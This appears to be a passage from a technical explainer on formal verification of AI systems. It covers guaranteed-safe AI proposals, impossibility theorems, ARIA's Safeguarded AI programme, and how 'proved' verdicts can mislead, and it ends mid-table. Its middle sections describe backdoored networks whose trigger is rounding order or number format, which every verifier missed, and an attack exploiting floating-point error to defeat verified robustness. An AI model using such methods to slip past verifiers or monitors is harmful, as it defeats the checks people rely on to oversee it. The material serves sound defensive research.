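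Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of approaches with three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can check its output.

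"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is near the bottom, at level 1. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The paper ranks specifications on a similar scale. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as those for ACAS Xu, are at level 3, while a level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every situation.

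A world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system is safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The benchmark with a cart balancing a pole has 500 steps. If ε were one in a million, the guarantee would be about 99.95%, but at one in a thousand it would be only 61%, even with a flawless proof. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard when an AI is doing things nobody has seen before.

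People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them. The ARCH-COMP benchmark whose verdict depended on the pilot's choice of acceleration is a small example. A model that allows for everything a person might do is more trustworthy, but it may leave nothing that can be proved. For example, if readers might do anything with a chatbot's answer, almost no answer can be proved harmless.

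### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing tool for Python, criticizes these plans in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one safety method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. One of his objections is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million.

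Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids this problem by replacing the network with code designed to be verifiable. The objection that verifying software in general is undecidable doesn't apply either, because developers only have to verify the code they designed for that purpose. The seL4 and Signal proofs show that designing code for verification can work when people know what the code should do.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that the strength of neural networks lies in learning. They argue that a trained network is just one way to organise a computation, so conventional code could do the same job equally fast. That may be true, but a trained network is already a program, and the difficulty is finding an equivalent that is simple enough to reason about. Their example of older methods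 beating neural networks is interpolation in a few dimensions, which is a very different task from holding a conversation.

He also objects that someone must still show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather spend that effort listing specific threats and examining each one. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps where engineers can test the assumptions, as they can for an aircraft or a power grid, but much less with the effects of advice on millions of readers.

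Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world. But a safety proof has to cover every possible course of events, whereas a plan only has to work in one. The AI's predictions may also be encoded in weights that nobody can interpret.

DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers to operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. Engineers can specify and prove a more modest property, that the machine never produces a sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. This answers the objection but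 gives up most of the original requirement, because it doesn't cover a new pathogen, or a known one that someone orders in harmless-looking pieces from several machines.

Even when a proof is perfect, people who didn't carry out the verification need some reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see which weights produce the answers, and a buyer can't compare every transistor in a device with its formal description. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

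The method could also come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might have to be as capable as a human before it could turn all its own knowledge into code. Since they wrote, AI has become very good at writing proofs, as the Signal project showed, but there has been no comparable advance in specifying harm or modelling society.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified tools can't replace work on the safety of general AI, even if people try to build only tools. A user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action would be best and automatically carrying out its answers.

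### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers go further than these critics and argue that safety proofs for advanced AI are mathematically impossible. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a function that decides, for any program and description of the world, whether running the program would harm humans. Their proof uses a program that runs another program and then harms humans, so deciding whether the first program is harmful would also decide whether the second ever stops. This is the construction behind Rice's theorem and, like that theorem, it doesn't rule out verifying a particular AI. Containment also doesn't require a perfect classifier, because a gatekeeper can block every program it can't prove harmless, although this means blocking some harmless ones.

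In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Maximo and colleagues (2025) treat alignment as a property of the outputs a model gives for its inputs. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. But they observe that developers can build aligned systems from components already proved to be aligned, and they propose architectures that always halt.

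A chatbot that stops after 1,000 tokens always halts, and if its prompts also have a maximum length, any exact property of its answers is decidable. Undecidability therefore doesn't prevent a proof that its answers are aligned, but nobody can go through 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts or write down exactly what an aligned answer is.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, as they define these terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if a group of people assumes that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

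The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program stops on every input. Let A be the AI system, and let t be a complete record of A judging a program p. In simplified form, the problem that A can't solve is this program:

```
def godel_program(p, t):
    if not is_record_of_A(t, p):
        return 0
    if verdict(t) != "always stops":
        return 0
    return p(p, t) + 1    # run p, then return something else
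```

Only the last line could run forever, and the program reaches it only if A has output the verdict that p always stops. If A is accurate, p stops, so godel_program always stops too. But if A gave this verdict about godel_program itself, with t as the record, then running godel_program on its own text and t would return a number equal to itself plus one, which is impossible. So A can never give that verdict, although anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that godel_program always stops.

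The human's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that A is accurate. A could prove the same conditional statement, "if A is accurate, this program always stops", but it can't drop the condition. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, finding routes through a network, and systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

The main theorem applies only to accurate verifiers, so it doesn't constrain a language model that sometimes makes false claims. For each accurate verifier, the theorem gives a specific program that the verifier must leave undecided. That program contains a description of the verifier itself, and a different verifier might settle it. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that A has some particular safety property.

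### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of the guaranteed-safe approach. It has moved away from its original aim, for reasons unrelated to these theorems. Dalrymple designed it to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check an AI's decisions against a world model and a specification before anyone used them to run, for example, an energy network. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers.

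In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme because AI was improving faster than he had expected and he thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the required abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, writes that £18 million went from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

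The agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan relied on the possibility that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which is no longer possible. The programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites more teams to build software components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

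ARIA stopped before testing the original plan at scale, so the change doesn't show that the plan was impossible. But the new projects concern software, which interacts mostly with other software and has many requirements that people can write down exactly.

### Proofs about the software around a model

A proof about a component can hold whatever the model inside the system does. Suppose an agent may spend up to £100, and all its payments go through this program:

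```
spent = 0
while True:
    amount = agent(spent)             # a whole number of pounds
    if 0 < amount <= 100 - spent:
        pay(amount)
        spent = spent + amount
```

The loop invariant is that `spent` equals the total paid so far and is at most 100. It holds at the start. A payment goes through only if the amount is at most 100 − `spent`, so the new total is still at most 100. If the program refuses the payment, nothing changes. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so it applies to a network of any size.

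The proof holds only if the rest of the system gives the agent no other way to pay and no way to change the variable `spent`, and if the function `pay` transfers exactly the stated amount. Even then, the agent could send all £100 to a fraudster. Preventing this would require a specification of who counts as a fraudster, which raises the same difficulty as specifying harmful advice.

Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access rules, can be used to decide which requests go through. *Cedar* (2024), by Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, describes proofs in Lean that the system refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides any rule permitting it. The proofs don't show that the rules themselves are well chosen. They apply to a Lean model of the language, and the developers use random tests to compare that model with the Rust code that people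 run.

For physical systems, Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller can be an unverified neural network. The monitor tracks the state of the system and switches to the backup while there is still time to avoid danger. The safety proof has to cover the monitor, the backup and the physics, but it needs no assumptions about the network's output.

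A proof can also cover the code an AI writes when it can't cover the AI itself. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to port the compression library zlib to Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. As with the one-line compression requirement discussed earlier, the theorem guarantees that no data is lost but not that files get smaller. It also covers only this program, so the next one the AI writes will need its own proof.

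## Checking what a successful proof covers

A "proved" verdict can mislead in three ways, and each needs its own check. The specification may miss what people wanted, the program that runs may differ from the one in the proof, or the verifier may be wrong.

### Properties that are true but useless

Because a specification file describes a violation, an impossible input condition also leads to "proved". Suppose an engineer adds an upper limit on the distance to property 1 for ACAS Xu, but drops a digit:

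```
(assert (>= X[0,0] 55947.691))  ; distance in feet
(assert (<= X[0,0] 6076.0))     ; should be 60760.0
```

No distance meets both conditions, so a sound and complete verifier will report "proved" for any network, even one with random weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in C programs, where an assumption that no input meets makes a property "vacuously correct". To catch this mistake, the engineer can delete the output condition and run the verifier again. It should now report "refuted" and supply an input from the region. If it still reports "proved", the region is empty.

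Inspecting that input can also show that the region may be in the wrong place. The ACAS Xu network files used in competitions expect scaled inputs, in which 55,947.691 feet becomes 0.6. If someone enters the distance in feet, the proof will cover only inputs tens of thousands of times larger than any the network receives in flight.

Local robustness can be useless too. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, so it is robust around every picture at every distance under any definition that accepts a stable answer, right or wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses such a definition. If the definition requires the correct label instead, the classifier fails on nine-tenths of the pictures in CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. A good way to test any specification is to look for an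 obviously bad program that meets it.

### Robustness at the test images

Researchers usually summarise robustness proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label to every input within the set distance. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy at a distance of 2/255 is 66.04%, and the verifier timed out on another 6.58%.

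The 66.04% figure represents 6,604 separate proofs, each covering a small box around one photograph. A new photograph of a cat will almost certainly lie outside all these boxes. Even a second picture of the same cat, taken a moment later, would usually differ by more than two steps in many of its 3,072 colour values. Together, the boxes contain fewer than one in 10⁵²⁴⁷ of all possible pictures, although most pictures outside them look like random noise.

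We can still estimate from the figure that the verifier will succeed on about 66% of new photographs, give or take a percentage point, if they come from the same source as the test set. The estimate may not hold if the camera or the subjects change. An operator could also run the verifier on each new photograph, but without the correct label, a proof would show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

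### Rounding and the order of addition

Proofs about neural networks usually treat every weight and input as a real number. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to 2²⁴, the computer rounds the result back down to 2²⁴. The same three numbers can therefore have different sums:

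| Calculation | Real numbers | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result depends on both the number format and the order of addition. That order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once (the batch size), even if the network's weights stay the same. On parallel hardware, it can also vary between runs.

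Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). For real numbers, its output never falls when x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A correct proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the code. The error is tiny, but it can matter when two classes have almost equal scores.

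In 2020 Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker could exploit such errors in normally trained networks. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness around it. Then they used MIPVerify to find the input in that region that came closest to changing the answer, and altered this input by tiny random amounts until the running network gave a different label.

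They tried this on 32 images from each collection, with five implementations of the network's convolution layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved. Of these 82 counterexamples, 32 came from a fast implementation with larger rounding errors. The researchers deliberately searched at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the error rate for ordinary images would be much lower. They also warned against informal safety margins, such as proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 but claiming it only at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is wide enough.

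### Networks that change when deployed

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose output depends heavily on rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a hidden unit can add 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In that order the sum is 512. If 2²⁴ comes first and −2²⁴ last, rounding removes each 1 as the computer adds it, and the sum is 0. The rest of the network classifies digits differently depending on this sum.

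This is a backdoor whose trigger is the computer rather than the input. The same network can label 98.11% of the test digits correctly on one system and 0.11% on another. Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on several such networks. For the backdoors triggered by the order of addition, they also ran the networks in eight environments, which differed in library, processor and batch size:

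| Trigger | Where the backdoor was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit format | in the format its designers chose | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The first row is the most worrying, because every verifier missed a backdoor that was easy to activate. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't solve the problem, because it would give a correct verdict about the real-number network rather than the network people actually run.

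Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a switch like this, so the risk is greatest when a network comes from someone the buyer doesn't trust. If the program always performs its operations in the same order, interval arithmetic that follows the same order and rounding rules gives correct limits. If the order can vary, a verifier could use a general limit on the rounding error. Provided that the computer rounds each addition correctly, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

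(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order. For the sum with 512 ones, this is about 1,026, so a verifier that used the limit would not rule out a result of 0. But the limit is usually far larger than the real error, and in a deep network the allowances add up until many true properties end in "unknown". Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that the proof and the program can match exactly.

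### Verifying the code itself

Another option is to translate the network into C and use a verifier for ordinary software. The C code specifies the order of operations, and these verifiers reason about floating-point numbers directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has 912 problems ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answer to most problems in advance, either because of how they had built the problem or because a computer could test every input.

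With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools on average gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no definite verdict on the other 86%. About one in five definite verdicts was wrong, which is far too many for a safety case. Giving the tools source code for functions such as tanh made little difference.

These were mostly 2024 versions of the tools, and most had already improved greatly since *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) published a first set of 607 problems. The Signal proof shows that proofs about machine code are now possible, but encryption uses whole-number arithmetic, so it avoids the rounding problem.

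Rounding can also remove a violation. Manino and colleagues took 208 false properties from an earlier neural-network competition and ran the recorded counterexamples on the C versions of the networks. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples worked. Those properties may be true of the C program even though they are false when the network is computed with real numbers.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

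Verifiers are programs and have bugs of their own. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers penalised these tools in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles written as networks (14) |
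| ACT | 10 | distorted handwritten digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles written as networks (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | networks with planted counterexamples (1) |

The totals combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so we can't tell from them how many false properties a tool reported as proved. Agate was a new tool, and its developer traced many of the penalties to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The best tools refuted 662 of the sentence-classifier properties, and Agate lost points on almost exactly that many, so many of its verdicts were probably right but had bad counterexamples. SobolBox is unsound by design because it only samples the inputs. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the other errors.

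The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted an input that missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. If one tool proved that a score never exceeds 1,500 and another submitted an input with a score just below 1,500 as a counterexample, both answers could count as correct.

Under the 2026 rule, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property, the counterexample counts against every tool that reported "proved". If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use its answer against other tools. The fixed software makes the check repeatable, but it uses floating-point numbers, so another computer could give a different result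 for an input very close to the limit.

A false "proved" verdict still goes unpenalised if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported "proved" for every problem in the vision-transformer benchmark, and the results later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 may be right, but the organisers penalised ACT on seven of the eight false properties in the benchmark with distorted digits. The proofs that no other tool matched therefore need independent confirmation.

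### Planted counterexamples

The organisers know the answers to some benchmarks in advance. The logic puzzles in the table are 3-SAT formulas with known answers, encoded as networks in much the same way as the small puzzle with a, b and c. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples.

Researchers chose particular inputs and trained each network to misclassify them, while also training it to answer correctly on the nearby inputs that an automated search could find. In two networks they examined, changing a planted input by less than 0.001 was typically enough to restore the correct answer. The final set has 26 small networks and 206 counterexamples that strong searches failed to find, including one search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. A verifier that reports "proved" for a property with one of these counterexamples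 is wrong.

The four verifiers tested reported no false proofs on the plain ReLU networks, but three of them did on other types of network. One network used average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their average. On that network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of all nine false properties when they split on units. When they split on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of six and NeuralSAT of three.

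Both tools used the same library, auto_LiRPA, to calculate limits. The library treated the distance between neighbouring patches as equal to their width, and gave wrong limits without warning when the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if they share code.

The 2023 version of Marabou, a neural network verifier, reported that it had proved 19 of 20 false properties of two vision transformers and all ten false properties of a network with tanh units. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but didn't find the exact cause.

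### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the program on it. A "proved" verdict can be checked using a proof certificate, which records the proof in enough detail for a separate, much simpler program to confirm it.

The small network with two ReLUs is a good example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the property is that y is at most 2.5. A certificate could list the three final cases and the input limits to combine in each:

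| Case | Limit from the network | Input limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ ≤ 0 | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≤ 0 | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | y ≤ 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each limit follows from the network, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, and its checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or the multipliers. A theorem by Gyula Farkas guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, so this method works for any finished branch-and-bound proof about a ReLU network.

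A proof with millions of cases may need a huge certificate. Zhou and colleagues also note that this approach is tied to particular verifiers and can't check most others. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require certificates for "proved" verdicts. Such a certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, but it covers only the network as computed with exact real numbers, unless the checker also accounts for rounding.

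### Lean's kernel

The proof assistant Lean separates finding a proof from checking it in the same way. This theorem covers the program `total` from the first section:

```
theorem total_limit (x : Int) : x + (100 - x) ≤ 150 := by
  omega
```

The word `omega` calls an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic. The procedure writes out a full proof, and Lean's kernel then checks every step. If a bug in `omega` produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel is small enough for experts to review, and separate programs can recheck the proofs it accepts.

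The proof assistant Lean can accept an incomplete proof, because it lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing part and gives only a warning. Users can check for these gaps with the command `#print axioms`, which lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, including any use of `sorry`.

Here is a theorem that the kernel accepts and that looks like a guarantee for a bank account:

```
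theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : Nat) :
    balance - payment ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

In Lean, `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which are never negative, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. In this theorem, 50 − 80 is therefore 0, while a banking program that uses ordinary integers would calculate −30. The proof is correct, but the theorem holds for every balance and every payment, so it doesn't show that the program prevents overdrafts.

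### What to state when reporting a proof

A careful report gives readers enough information to repeat these checks:

1. The property, in words and in the formal language, with an example of an input it covers.
2. The range of inputs covered, and any important inputs outside it.
3. The exact program, identified by a checksum of its file, and any scaling or other processing that the proof leaves out.
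4. The arithmetic. If the proof covers floating-point numbers, the report should name the number format, software and hardware. Jia and Rinard asked developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.
5. Any assumptions about the surroundings, such as how a pilot responds to an advisory.
6. The verifier's version and settings, whether its method is sound, and whether an independent program checked a certificate.
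7. All the verdicts, including "refuted" and "unknown". For property 1 in 2017, that means 41 networks proved and four unknown.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, "66% certified accuracy" would become: "For 6,604 of the 10,000 test photographs, α,β-CROWN reported a proof that the real-number version of this network gives the correct label to every picture within 2/255 of the photograph. It timed out on 658 others. No independent program has checked the proofs, and they don't cover rounding errors on the device that runs the network."

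## Finding out why a proof failed

AutoProof, a verifier for the programming language Eiffel, can fail to verify a short function that should return the largest number in a list. It reports only that a condition on the result "may be violated". The function may still be correct, as Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026) note in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*. The engineer still has to find the cause of the failure, because each cause needs a different repair.

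### Seven possible causes

| Cause | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks the property | A loop stops before the last number in a list | Correct the program |
| The specification is wrong | A rule for bank deposits doesn't exclude negative amounts | Correct the specification |
| An auxiliary statement is too weak | "The pile is never negative" in the counter game | Find a stronger statement |
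| The relaxation is too loose | The small network's first limit of 3, when the property needs 2.5 | Split the problem into cases |
| Time or memory ran out | Property 1 on four ACAS Xu networks in 2017 | Use more computing power or a better method |
| The tool doesn't support the program | A verifier for ReLU networks receives one with sigmoid units | Change the tool or rewrite the program |
| No proof exists from the chosen axioms | A program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms | Use stronger axioms |

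Only the first two causes can produce a genuine counterexample. It proves that the program and the specification conflict, but a person has to decide which to change.

A proof can also fail for several reasons at once. A loose relaxation forces the verifier to split more often, which uses up the time limit. Either a tighter relaxation or a longer limit might then fix the timeout.

### Contracts that promise too little

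Verifiers for ordinary software usually check one function at a time. If the function calls another one, the verifier ignores the second function's code and relies on its contract, a statement of what it requires and what it guarantees. This keeps large proofs manageable, but it also means that a proof can fail when all the code is correct:

```
def add_two(x):     # contract: the result is at least x + 1
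    return x + 2

def add_six(x):     # contract: the result is at least x + 4
    return add_two(add_two(add_two(x)))
```

The second function always returns x + 6, so it satisfies its contract. The verifier can't prove this because the contract of `add_two` guarantees an increase of only 1 per call, which gives x + 3 after three calls. The fix is to strengthen that contract, and no amount of extra computing time would help.

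The example is adapted from Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015), in *Your Proof Fails?*, who developed a way to diagnose failed proofs about C programs by testing. They distinguish three classes of failure. In a non-compliance, the code and the specification conflict. In a subcontract weakness, the contract of a called function or a loop promises too little. In a prover incapacity, neither problem exists, and the prover just didn't find the proof. Their tool, StaDy, works in four steps:

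1. It turns the specification into checks that run with the program, then generates tests that try to make a check fail. A failed check means non-compliance.
2. If no check fails, it replaces one call or loop with code that may do anything its contract allows, and tests again. It does this for each call and loop in turn. If the altered program fails on an input that the original handles correctly, that contract is too weak.
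3. If this finds nothing, it replaces all the calls and loops at once and repeats the tests.
4. If the tests have covered every path through the program without a failure, the diagnosis is prover incapacity. If they have covered only some paths, the cause remains unknown.

For `add_six`, the first step finds no error. The second doesn't either, because replacing one call still leaves an increase of at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The third step allows a result of x + 3, which exposes the weakness.

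Petiot and colleagues' main example concerns lists that start with 0 and in which each later number is at least 0 and at most one more than the number before it. A function computes the next list in a fixed order. It searches from the right for a number that isn't larger than its left neighbour, adds 1 to it and sets everything after it to 0, so 0, 1, 1, 2 becomes 0, 1, 2, 0. The prover can verify the correct version completely. Each of these four mistakes makes the proof fail:

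| Mistake | Class of failure |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the requirement that the input list follows the rule | Non-compliance |
| Adding 2 instead of 1 | Non-compliance |
| Stating that the search loop may change the list, when it changes only a counter | Subcontract weakness |
| Leaving out a helper statement that no number exceeds its position in the list | Prover incapacity |

For the first mistake, StaDy produced a counterexample, a list whose only number is −214,739. The code is correct in the last two rows. The helper statement in the last row rules out numbers too large for the computer to store, and the prover can't derive it because doing so requires induction. StaDy couldn't test every path for lists of any length, so it first reported "unknown". When the team limited the lists' length, StaDy covered every path and diagnosed prover incapacity. The same cause is likely, but not proven,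 for longer lists.

To measure how often the diagnosis succeeds, the team took 20 correct programs of 35 to 100 lines and made 928 altered versions, each with one change to the code or the specification. The prover verified 80 of them. Of the other 848, the first step classified 776 as non-compliant, and the contract tests found a counterexample for 48 more. StaDy explained 824 of the 848 failures (97.2%), although each round of tests was limited to five seconds.

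That rate would probably be lower in an ordinary project. The team had deliberately introduced errors into correct programs, so nearly every failure involved an error that the tests could find. A failure caused by prover incapacity has no counterexample, and Petiot and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study such failures sufficiently.

### Turning a failed proof into a test

StaDy generates its own tests, but the prover has often already found a suitable input. AutoProof relies on a solver that tries to prove a property by searching for values that violate it. If the solver finds some, it records them in files that can be hundreds of lines long, in a format meant for specialists. *A failed proof can yield a useful test* (Huang and Meyer, 2022) presents Proof2Test, a tool that converts these values into a test the programmer can run.

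The test gave the list 0, 8 to the function that should return the largest number in a list. The function returned 0 because its loop ended before reaching the last number. A programmer can correct this by changing the condition that ends the loop.

A class for bank accounts shows why a counterexample doesn't settle whether the code or the specification is at fault. Proof2Test produced these three cases:

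- A withdrawal of 1 from a balance of 10 left 11. The code added the amount instead of subtracting it.
- A deposit of −5 reduced a balance of 38 to 33, although the contract said that a deposit always increases the balance. The code did the right arithmetic, but the contract should have required a positive amount.
- A transfer of 1 from an account to itself left the balance unchanged, although the contract said that it would fall by 1. Huang and Meyer suggest requiring two different accounts.

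The researchers then inserted one error at a time into nine small programs, which gave them 49 failed proofs. Proof2Test generated a test from each failed proof. Of these tests, 37 failed and 12 passed.

The 37 failing tests reproduced the violation that had made the proof fail. In some cases a function didn't produce the result its contract specified, or called another function without meeting that function's requirements. In others, a loop started in the wrong state, broke its invariant or made no progress towards stopping.

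All 12 passing tests came from incomplete specifications. The prover had found a violation that the contracts allowed but the actual code did not produce, as with `add_six`. A passing test therefore usually means that a contract or loop invariant needs strengthening.

Counterexamples are easier to understand when they are small. In the 2026 article, Huang and colleagues describe a solver whose first counterexample to the same condition was a list of 11,800 numbers. Their tool reran the solver until it found one with two numbers, 0 and 1. In most cases, this process shrank the values by more than 80% and took fewer than four extra runs on average.

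They also used counterexamples to generate repairs automatically. Their tool found at least one repair that made the proof succeed for 82.5% of 80 failed proofs, but programmers approved a repair for only 37.5%. The tool may change the contract as well as the code, so it can make a proof succeed by requiring less of the program. A person still needs to check that the repair is the right one.

### Is it usually the programmer's fault?

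Huang and Meyer write that "the culprit is almost always the programmer, not the tool", meaning that either the code or the specification is wrong or incomplete. Their experiment can't test this claim, because they put an error into every program themselves. Mermet and Simon take a similar view in *Using Proof Failures to Help Debugging MAS*, a study of systems with several interacting agents. They say that most failed proofs in their method come from mistakes in the specification, and that true but unprovable statements generally don't arise in real cases.

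Their own example involves a timing error. A producer grinds wheat into flour and puts it on a shelf that holds two pounds, and a consumer takes two pounds at a time to make bread. The producer checks that the shelf has room, then uses a pound of wheat, then adds a pound of flour.

The prover failed on two of the 18 statements about this system. In one, it couldn't prove that the amount of flour stays the same between the producer's two steps. With one producer and one consumer, the amount always stays the same, because the consumer starts only when the shelf is full. But if there are two producers and one pound on the shelf, both can check for room before either adds flour, and the shelf ends up with three pounds. Tests with a single producer would never reveal this problem, but the unproved statement points to the missing condition.

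Proofs can also fail when the code is clearly correct. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-handling code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The code and its specification hadn't changed, but a newer version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Provers use rules of thumb to decide what to try next, and a change that helps with most programs can make some proofs harder to find. Ochem gave the task to an AI agent, which repaired the proof in about an hour. The agent later cut the time limit the prover needed from 600 seconds to 120.

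A correct loop invariant may still be too weak to prove the property. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the property is that a number x never equals 700. The invariant "x is positive" is true but doesn't help, because 700 is also positive. The invariant "dividing x by 7 leaves a remainder of 3" proves the property, because 700 is a multiple of 7. Both invariants hold for a loop that starts with x = 3 and keeps adding 7.

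Wei and colleagues asked language models to suggest invariants for 866 C programs with loops, and a conventional verifier then tried to use them. They examined 50 of the cases that timed out:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The invariant just repeated the property, or nearly did | 23 |
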